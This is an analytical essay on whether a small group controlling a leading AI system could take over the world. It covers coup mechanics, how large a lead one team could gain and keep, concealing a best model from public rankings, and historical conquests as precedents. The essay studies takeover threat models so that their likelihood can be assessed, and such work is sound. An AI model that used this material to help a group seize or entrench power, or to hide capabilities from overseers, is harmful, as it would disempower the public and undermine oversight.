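# Whether a small team with a decisive technological lead could take over the world, and how much that possibility should count in decisions

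## The question, and how to state a scenario so that it can be assessed

Writers on the future of technology have argued since at least the 1990s over whether a few people with sole control of a powerful invention could use it to take lasting control of the world. In the 1990s they considered nanotechnology and self-improving software, and today they consider artificial intelligence. Anyone who has to act on the possibility, such as a funder or legislator, must judge how likely such a takeover is and how much weight to give an outcome so extreme and uncertain against ordinary goods that are nearly certain.

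An early exchange on the first judgement took place in September 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to change human life radically. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started it with *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), in which he complained that visions of the future assume too much self-sufficiency. One of his targets was the "local singularity", in which a single group advances so fast that it outgrows everyone else. David Blenkinsop, another member, saw nothing new in that, since a coup also involves a few people seizing the connections that control an army. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), Hanson agreed that the two were alike but pointed to a difference. People have long feared a military coup against the whole world, so they watch for it and stop it early, whereas supposedly few would be watching for a sudden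 technical advance. Hanson wrote that the usual fear was of "a small lab or county taking over" ("county" may be a slip for "country"), and he found that fear hard to take seriously.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, largely agreed with Hanson about how large a group a sudden takeover would require. In his reply (1999), he put the minimum at a small country or a major corporation, and thought a large country even more likely. He thought a small lab could do it only if AI was already doing part of the design work when somebody built the first assembler, a machine that would put objects together molecule by molecule. Hanson answered "Fair enough" in his second reply (1999), and the 2001 revision of *Dreams of Autarky* describes a takeover by a small country or large corporation. They still disagreed about how hard a takeover would be. Yudkowsky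 thought even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries. Hanson compared this to the problem that defeats Pinky and the Brain, cartoon mice who try to conquer the world in every episode.

Yudkowsky's proviso about AI is the part of the exchange that matters most now. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. They think even one person with such AI could seize control of a state, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about taking over the world.

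### Terms that are easy to run together

A takeover happens when a group gains lasting control over the decisions that matter worldwide and nobody can remove it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) gives a similar definition with three stages: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and the new order entrenches itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. Separating the stages is useful because a group can complete one and fail at the next. The definition is broader than the question here, since it covers slow routes as well as surprise takeovers. For example, a company might gradually capture most of the economic gains from AI.

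A coup is an illegal seizure of one state's government, so it is smaller than a world takeover. Powell and Thyne, two political scientists whose dataset lists coups worldwide since 1950, use a stricter definition. They count only open attempts by soldiers or other powerful state insiders to remove whoever holds executive power, and they call an attempt successful if the plotters keep control for at least seven days. That definition excludes a seizure of power by a company's staff or by a president who dismantles the courts. Both cases are relevant to AI, so the broader definition is more useful here. A success rate taken from their data, however, measures only how often plotters kept control of one country for at least a week.

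Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This describes a capability, not a takeover itself, and Bostrom asks separately whether a project that had the advantage would use it to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world. Later definitions differ. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to sustain its position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening essay of a series on possible routes to domination, requires only that the holder be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. But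 it also requires that the holder plausibly have the political will to do so, on the grounds that a weapon no democracy would ever use gives a democracy no advantage. Including political will is sensible when comparing weapons, but for someone assigning probabilities it obscures the difference between whether a group could take over and whether it would, which are questions with different evidence.

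Whether a technological lead is decisive also depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have let its owners dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A small team, finally, means anything from one person to a few dozen who know the plan and direct it, however many other people or machines work for them without knowing the plan. An assessor therefore learns very little from the number of people employed. Bostrom separates the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and the Manhattan Project shows how different these groups can be. In the discussion under the guide, Grace finds it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but adds that any small group inside the effort would have found it hard. Many of the scientists wanted international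 control of atomic energy after the war, but Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that their views carried little weight because they no longer controlled nuclear policy.

Taking over the world is also different from devastating it, which requires far less. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could set off a nuclear explosion. A few people willing to do this could destroy the world's cities, but they would not govern anything afterwards. Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A group could cause that much damage and still be further from taking over the world than when it started.

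Mass destruction becomes more likely as a technology spreads, but a takeover requires the technology to stay in few hands. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that rivals and eventually open models will match its offensive abilities, and that targeted political disruption will then require far fewer people. The post concludes that this makes some kinds of coup more plausible. That may be true for a single state at a vulnerable moment, but the same spread would deprive any one group of the exclusive position it needs to take over the world.

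### Five things to settle before giving a probability

The claim "a small group could use AI to take over the world" is too vague to assign a sensible probability to, because two careful readers will picture different events and so estimate different things. A scenario can be assessed once it states who is in the group, what only they control, what they must overcome, how long they have, and what counts as success.

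A description of the group needs to include its members' positions as well as their number. Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup, and they start with very different assets. At the outset, a chief executive has computers but, unlike a general, no lawful command over anyone in uniform.

The important word in the second item is "only". Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check, and that the danger comes from just a few people having access to the most capable system. Similarly, Grace argues that AI systems might together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anybody a decisive advantage, because different owners control different copies. The statement should also give the lead over the nearest rival in both calendar time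 and capability, because a rival three months behind may be almost level or far too weak to compete, depending on how fast the leader is improving.

Counting soldiers can give a misleading picture of what the group must overcome. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why a minority of an army can carry out a successful coup. The plotters succeed if everyone in the army comes to expect it, because few soldiers want to be on the losing side of a fight with their colleagues. This works only within a single army, because foreign forces answer to their own governments and have no reason to follow whoever seizes power in another country. Anyone proposing a scenario in which a national coup leads to world takeover therefore has to specify what happens to the other states, especially those with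 nuclear weapons.

The time available matters because access to the technology can be brief. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage by controlling a superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) for a few hours, or whether this would take the days of control that a military coup might provide. An assessor should know what begins this period and what ends it, which will usually be a rival catching up or an outsider finding out.

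The definition of success needs the most care. Seven days in power is clearly too little, and nobody can observe whether a group keeps power indefinitely, so a forecast needs an observable substitute, for example that ten years later no other body can remove the group. Loose wording also admits cases that few people who worry about a takeover have in mind. By the test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an enforceable treaty that set up a single international AI project and strongly punished defecting countries would give the project's collective leadership a decisive strategic advantage.

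Changing a single item in the scenario can change the question. For example, a company's insiders with exclusive access to the best AI have to get past their own colleagues and government before they face any foreign state, and they have no public office to give their orders authority. Discovery is therefore a serious threat to them from the first day.

Much of this no longer applies if the group includes a head of government, who already has legitimacy and a chain of command. The obstacles are then courts, legislatures and officials who refuse unlawful orders. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where the gradual removal of checks turned a democracy of several decades' standing into an authoritarian state, with no single day on which the coup took place. AI would help such a leader by replacing people who might refuse orders. But the leader would then control only one country. Forethought argues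 that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development could ultimately let its leaders control the rest of the world as well, if very rapid progress had given that country extreme dominance. This second step needs a separate probability estimate.

A takeover by a whole state is a different scenario from a takeover by a small team. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly" in which one state's AI upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to that state's will. Thousands of officials could know about such a programme, and rivals who saw it coming might turn to preventive action. Even if this scenario is fairly likely, that tells us little about whether twenty people in an office could take over. A scenario can also be too narrow. Each added detail makes it less probable, so a funder who cares about any small-team takeover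 has to add up the probabilities of the different variants instead of assessing only one.

### Expected value

The usual starting point for the second judgement, how much weight the scenario deserves, is expected value. List the possible outcomes of an act, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add the results:

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that act A leads to the first outcome, v₁ is the value of that outcome, and so on for all n outcomes. Suppose a driver can pay $4 for parking or risk a $50 fine, and the chance of an inspection is one in ten. Not paying has an expected value of 0.1 × (−$50) + 0.9 × $0 = −$5. Paying costs $4 for certain, so on this measure the driver should pay. Philosophers mostly speak of expected utility instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* describes it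 as the same kind of weighted average, with utility measuring how far an outcome is preferable to the alternatives. Using utility instead of money matters when the same $50 fine would be a nuisance to one driver but would take a week's food money from another.

Tiny probabilities of huge outcomes cause trouble when we weigh choices by multiplying probability by value. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion lives then counts the same as saving ten people for certain, and a larger imagined stake can always make up for a smaller chance. Philosophers call a case where such a stake seems to force an absurd choice Pascal's mugging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

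### The running case

A single scenario can serve for both judgements throughout. It is set in the very large lab from the 1999 exchange, but the group is now only the few people inside the lab who direct the plan.

| What the scenario must state | The running case |
|---|---|
| Who is in the group | Twenty insiders at the leading AI company, with no head of government among them |
| What only they control | Sole use of an AI system well ahead of any rival's |
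| What they must overcome | Their colleagues and board, their own government, and then every other state, including those with nuclear weapons |
| How long they have | Until a rival draws level or an outsider discovers the plan, whichever comes first |
| What counts as success | Lasting control over the decisions that matter worldwide, with nobody able to remove them |

The figure of twenty is illustrative, as is every probability, cost or number of lives attached to the case. Nobody has measured these figures. They let readers follow the arithmetic and substitute their own.

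## Estimating how large a lead one team could gain and keep

A group that builds a better tool can use it to build the next one. If each improvement helps to bring about others, and the group keeps them to itself, it might pull away from the rest of the world even though it started small. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the blog posts in which they argued about this mechanism in late 2008. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.)

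Yudkowsky's chapter on nanotechnology starts with computers, which seem to fit the mechanism because engineers use them to design better chips and programmers use software to write software. Yet no company or country turned a lead in computing into world supremacy, or even into the brief military advantage that the atomic bomb gave the United States. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a software firm with better tools still depends on its supply chain. It buys chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and it cannot make either supplier improve any faster.

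Yudkowsky expressed the idea with k, a number from nuclear physics. Here k is the number of further improvements, all of equal size, that each improvement makes possible inside the group. If k is below 1, each round of improvements is smaller than the last, and the total gain never exceeds 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement. If k is above 1, the rounds grow as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose each improvement would lead to 1.5 more if the group did everything itself, but suppliers do half the work and the group can improve only its own half. Then k is 0.75, and the total comes to four times the first improvement. If the group takes over enough of the supply chain to do 80 per cent of the work, k is 1.2, and ten rounds after the first, a round is about six times as large. Yudkowsky doubted that k could have stayed above 1 in computing even for a group that made its own chips.

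Nanotechnology worried him more, because a factory that assembles things from atoms could copy itself and build its own solar cells. He guessed that someone given a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, since it could not make more computers, but that someone given a self-copying factory with a library of finished designs might be able to.

Even then, a short lead might not be enough. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on self-copying machines, with one a week ahead. By one calculation such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but the group would still have to design weapons or surveillance systems before it could govern anyone. Its lead might also be unclear, because self-copying comes in degrees. When the leader's machines can make all their own parts, a rival's may already make 90 per cent of theirs. He was willing to believe that nobody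 would gain a sudden advantage from nanotechnology, mainly because design and debugging take a long time even when manufacturing is easy.

That reason no longer holds if the designers become fast. Yudkowsky went on to imagine a race to create uploads, human minds running as software, in a world that already had extremely powerful computers. At ten thousand times human speed, a team of uploads would do more than a year of research in an hour, so a one-day lead would be worth 27 years of research. He did not expect events to go this way, but he thought the example showed that a race becomes less stable as each competitor does more of its production and research in-house. An AI company whose systems do its research has moved that work in-house, though it still buys its chips.

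### Why the rest of the world usually keeps up

Hanson had already set out the main objection in *Dreams of Autarky*. The world economy doubled about every fifteen years over the twentieth century, and each part of it relied on advances made in the other parts. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. A group that cuts itself off to protect its gains therefore gives up most of what made them possible. In the example above, doing more of the work in-house increases the share of each improvement the group can use, but it may also reduce the 1.5.

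Hanson concluded that a local takeover requires a technology that a small group can keep improving at will, without advances in other areas, and whose progress alone is enough to take over the world. In 2001 he thought no such technology had yet appeared.

Hanson's test case in the 2008 debate was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right idea could get far ahead of everyone else, this one had an excellent chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large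 community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software did not make the team much better at thinking, whereas an AI that improved its own design would get better at making further improvements. This is a fair reply. Engelbart had a few dozen people, and a company that can run very many copies of an AI researcher might supply the thousands of small insights itself. But it can do this only if the insights come from thinking and experiments on its own computers. If they come from customers using a product in ordinary businesses, the company has to sell the product, and its rivals can buy it too.

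They also disagreed about whether AI systems would share what they learn. Yudkowsky thought that systems with different designs could not easily exchange knowledge, so each would have to learn for itself and one could get far ahead. Hanson expected designs to converge on common standards, as they do in most industries, and thought that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He also argued that AI would need a great deal of content from human culture. He may have been right about that, since language models depend on a vast amount of human writing. But one company can collect that writing and keep the model it trains to itself, so Yudkowsky may also have been right that one group could use such content alone.

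In discussing how much growth a takeover would require, Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that a single AI could grow by some twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology. He thought the argument would hold even if the rapid phase lasted two years.

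In a guest contribution to Grace's reading guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive, or double about thirteen times, to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project need not match half the world economy if it can overpower the right part of it, such as the armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. For insiders at a leading AI company, a billion-dollar budget is a more realistic starting point than a lone program that nobody has noticed.

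*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later list by Hanson of fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team could bring about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very fast because AI does the research. Two of the reasons are that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader's complaint that the works Hanson cites support these claims less strongly than Hanson states them. The point about geniuses is also a weaker reason to doubt that a company with a huge automated workforce could do it than to doubt that a brilliant team in a secret laboratory could.

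### How soon a second group follows

A lead also depends on how quickly others can repeat what the first group did. In January 1999 Billy Brown, a participant in a mailing-list discussion of military nanotechnology, suggested that the first group to use it would probably have a few weeks' lead, enough to leave the second hopelessly outmatched. He assumed that people would already know how to automate engineering by then. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on the long-term future at Oxford, was sceptical. Sandberg (1999) quotes Brown's suggestion, and his post three days later gives several reasons why the lead would not last.

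Sandberg argued that a second group would soon make the same breakthrough, since it would know it was possible and could pick up hints by watching the first. Investors would want a return, so the first group would put much of its new capacity into products. Somebody who disliked the plan might leak the technology. If progress soon ran into physical limits, later groups would reach them too and the lead would vanish, unless the leader had used the time to gain another advantage, such as an entrenched market position.

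Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had never assumed the first group would try to monopolize the technology. He expected naive researchers to publish their breakthroughs and somebody else to attempt the monopoly. But Sandberg (1999) pointed out that it is hard to monopolize what many others may already have downloaded, citing the Church of Scientology's failure to keep its secret papers off the internet. An AI model is also hard to monopolize once its trained parameters are public. Until then, the leader's main protection is that others do not know how it got its results.

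### A lead in months and a lead in ideas

Some people accept that many projects will advance together and still think one of them could end up far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would then be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

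Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those thirty years; if it runs a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. He thought a company could build such a lead because it can use everything that others publish while hiding its own discoveries, so it does not need to discover more than the rest of the world combined. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up much, since they would still depend on people and institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

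He described a leading project whose lead shrinks to six months, and he compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. That range looks too high. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster than it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

A few months later he found a more serious flaw and withdrew the original argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. If a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and its leader holds 300 that nobody else has, the leader is three years ahead. If the field then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, a rival can gain 300 ideas in under four months, so the lead shrinks to that even though the leader has lost nothing. A leader that finds a tenth of the new ideas itself and gets the rest from public sources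 adds 100 secret ideas a year. After three years it holds 600, which puts it about seven months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compared two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds ahead of the other. If each relies on its own engine, the gap stays at three seconds and the distance between them grows. If a strong wind, representing the progress that everyone shares, pushes both along, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that a leader responsible for only a small part of the general progress would find it very hard to keep its lead. He still thought a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did around 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research when progress began to accelerate.

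For a company whose AI begins to do AI research, the calculation looks like this. Suppose it is four months ahead and its research then runs ten times faster than normal. Its nearest rival needs four months to reach the same point, and in that time the company makes forty months' worth of ordinary progress. But AI may also help the rival to copy. If copying speeds up tenfold too, the rival gets there in about twelve days, and the company is only four months of ordinary progress ahead. In general:

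gap in ordinary progress = calendar lead at the start × speed of research ÷ speed of copying

Both speeds are multiples of today's.

| Speed of copying | Time the rival needs | Gap in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4 months | 40 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 20 months |
| Five times as fast | 24 days | 8 months |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 4 months |

Even a forty-month lead falls far short of Kokotajlo's standard of thirty years. A four-month lead would be equivalent to thirty years of normal progress only if research ran ninety times faster than normal and copying did not speed up at all. The standard is a rough analogy with wars between states, too rough to serve as a threshold, but the calculation shows how much the size of a lead depends on the speeds of research and copying.

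### Whether a lead could grow into most of the world economy

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a peaceful route to dominance. It assumes AI that can automate both mental and physical work, so that an economy can turn its output directly into more labour. That labour produces more output, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The paper acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

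Its growth equation is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is now a constant that sets the pace. Take two economies that do not trade, with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and set k at 0.01. After 1.5 periods the larger has grown to 600 and the smaller to 100, so the larger has 86 per cent of the total. After 1.6 periods it has 93 per cent. Yet the smaller economy is never more than 0.83 of a period behind. It reaches every level that the larger one reached, always by the same delay, and still becomes insignificant. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a stretch of growth before physical limits.)

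Trade makes this harder for the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks this possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A quarter share cannot itself rise eightfold, so the calculation only works for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 25:75 to 200:75 and give the United States 73 per cent. The leader would also have to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, at some cost. Forethought argues that a country might accept a sudden break in trade that cut output everywhere to a third, for example, if its economy was about to double every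 year or faster.

The most serious objection is that technology spreads. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. Companies in the leading country would also have strong incentives to sell abroad. For example, American AI companies would compete to instruct workers in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would make that effort. It mentions the possibility that a small group first seizes the country in a coup and then uses obedient AI to block such sales. A small team cannot count on blocking them before it controls a government, so this route starts only after the hardest domestic step,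 seizing power.

Forethought also asks whether a single company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, the machines and buildings that produce things. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for another nine months, its capital would have to double every month:

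$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note in the analysis, the calculation should start from the much stronger AI that an intelligence explosion in software would produce, which makes fast enough doubling more plausible. Overall, Forethought thinks a company could outgrow the world but probably would not. To do so, it would need its government not to intervene, although a company would find it easier than a country to stop its own people from selling the technology.

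### How far apart AI developers are

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, judges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The gap Cotra describes is at the low end of that range.

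Cotra does not find this reassuring. She argues that if AI comes to do AI research as well as people do, the company that is a few months ahead at that point has a good chance of quickly building AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Its lead in months would stay the same while its lead in capability grew, as in Forethought's equation. Kokotajlo's correction weakens her argument less than it might seem to, because it applies to a leader that gets most of its progress from outside, and a company with an enormous automated research staff might produce most of its own. The company would still need chips for experiments, and if rivals can buy as many, they may begin the same process before the leader has got very far.

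Public rankings cover only the models that companies let others test, so they cannot show how far ahead a company's best system is. Cotra raises the possibility that the leader will keep its most advanced AI for its own use. Three companies could then rank almost level while one of them used a much better model internally. The insiders in the running case would have strong reasons to keep their best model out of the rankings.

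Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also limit the lead by catching up. An assessor can measure their lag by checking how long an open model took to match a capability that a closed model showed on a known date. This gives a rough ceiling on how long a released capability stays exclusive.

Rivals catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company that sells access to its AI gives rivals those outputs. Rivals can also learn from announcements. Forethought notes that when OpenAI presented o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, the published graph of its results alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek in China then developed its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. A company can prevent both kinds of learning by keeping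 its best model and its results to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

### A checklist for estimating a lead

An assessor can combine these points by estimating a few quantities separately. The figures for the running case are illustrative.

| What to estimate | What to look at | Running case |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lead | How long the nearest rival would need to match the best system the group uses, released or not | 4 months |
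| Speed of research | How much faster the group's own research runs than research does today | 10 times |
| Speed of copying | Leaks, theft, hired staff, published results, distillation | 2 times |
| Dependence on outsiders | Chips, electricity, factories, money | Buys nearly all of them |
| Time the plan requires | Whether the lead outlasts the steps that depend on it | Unknown |

The first three rows give 4 × 10 ÷ 2, or twenty months of ordinary progress. A careful estimate would use a range for each, because the result is four months if research and copying both run at five times today's speed, but nearly seventeen years if research runs at fifty times today's speed and copying doesn't speed up. The fourth row is a check on the second, because a group that has to wait for a chip factory cannot run its whole plan at the speed of its software research.

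The most common mistake is to confuse a lead in calendar time with a lead in capability. Someone may dismiss a short lead because gaps of that length between products are ordinary, or multiply it by the speed of AI research and forget that rivals may be speeding up too.

People also tend to assume that all kinds of progress speed up equally. Software may improve fifty times faster than today while factories take almost as long to build as they do now. A group could then be decades ahead in program design but only a few weeks ahead in the number of drones it owns. Comparing the leader with the average competitor is also misleading. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that with more competitors, the best one tends to be further above the average but closer to the second best. A field crowded with weak AI companies can therefore make the leader look impossible to catch even when one rival is only weeks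 behind.

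## Checking the estimate against past conquests and monopolies

Christiano's estimate that a project would have to become about 10,000 times more productive rests on the assumption that a group must outproduce everyone else before it can take over. But some conquerors have taken over societies thousands of times larger than their own forces. We can check the assumption against history by listing cases in which somebody held a large advantage and seeing how often it led to control. The hard part is drawing up the list, because the choice of cases can determine the answer.

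### Three conquests in the early sixteenth century

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He had AI conquerors in mind, but the argument applies equally to people who control an AI system.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. He fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, until they became his allies, and then entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him for exceeding his orders, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital drove him out in June 1520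 with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and the city fell that August.

In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage soon after arriving and ruled the city through him. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), finds this hard to believe, because some 500 men with one translator depended on a quarter of a million people for their daily food. Cortés also had a legal reason to invent an early surrender, since his king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or lost a just war. Townsend thinks he seized Moctezuma in April 1520, when the rival Spanish force arrived. If so, he had less than three months of shaky control before he was expelled.

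Francisco Pizarro's victory in Peru was more sudden. He left Panama in January 1531 with three ships and 180 men (Pringle 2010, *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*). Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* dates the decisive ambush to 16 November 1532, when 168 Spaniards seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca and massacred his guards. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* puts the Inca army camped nearby at 80,000 and the Inca dead at more than 7,000. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro gave orders through his captive for some months, killed him, and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. The Spaniards' next puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

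Pizarro also took over a system that already let a few people rule many. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) estimates that 100,000 ethnic Incas governed an empire of 8 to 10 million people, so roughly one person in ninety was an ethnic Inca.

Afonso de Albuquerque tried to seize the Indian Ocean ports that controlled trade between Asia and Europe for the king of Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success by writing that he completed the plan by 1513. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his assault on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515. He did not try to rule the great empires inland.

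| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | About 500 at first, 900 at the final siege | 168 at the ambush | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technical edge | Steel, horses, guns, ships | Steel, horses, guns, ships | Better ships, armour and cannons, by a small margin |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 | Inca generals and factions | Rulers with local quarrels |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic before he arrived | Played no part |
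| Time taken | 28 months to take the capital | A day to seize the ruler, 40 years to complete control | About nine years |
| What he controlled | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Ports |

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these results. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that the other factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests.

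Kokotajlo developed the point a few months later in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which describes military takeover as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. Cortés's campaign in Mexico fits this description. His force grew from 500 to about 128,000 in 25 months, and hardly any of that growth was Spanish. That is eight doublings, or one about every three months.

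### How much disease, allies and weapons contributed

Readers of Kokotajlo's post, among them Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was mainly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo at first conceded this and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three history books, he withdrew the limit and said that his original claims were correct. His main argument was that even if disease had killed nine in ten people, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett replied that a society that loses so many people may also lose its chain of command, which would reduce its strength much more than its numbers.

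Historians have fairly good evidence for Mexico. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) rejects another historian's claim that the 1520 epidemic was mild, but also considers a death rate of one half too high. Smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés and reached the capital in September or October. It killed Cuitlahuac, whose warriors had nearly destroyed the Spaniards, after he had ruled for only eighty days. It also killed Cortés's most valuable Tlaxcalan supporter. But Cortés gained from the deaths of chiefs on both sides, since many towns, he wrote, asked him to name the successors.

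The order of events supports each side a little. As Kokotajlo stressed, Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and entered the capital before anyone there caught smallpox. But he had also lost the capital before the epidemic, and he retook it only afterward. Spanish reinforcements landed during the same months as the epidemic, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two mattered more.

The evidence for smallpox is much weaker in Peru. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the documents for smallpox there before 1558 "thin and contradictory". A research report from the InterAmerican Institute argues that the epidemic that killed Atahualpa's father was bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. If so, the Spaniards did not bring the disease that preceded them, and Pizarro was lucky to arrive just after an epidemic and a civil war. Albuquerque is important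 to Kokotajlo's reply because he had no help from disease, but he conquered the least.

The dispute over weapons matters more for AI, because Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on the Spaniards having had only a modest technical advantage. He points out that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Townsend describes a much larger gap, with metal armour making the Spaniards nearly impervious to arrows, three horses able to turn a desperate fight into a rout, and groups of two hundred men able to hold off huge numbers in open country. Cortés recorded only one Spanish death in several weeks of fighting after his expulsion.

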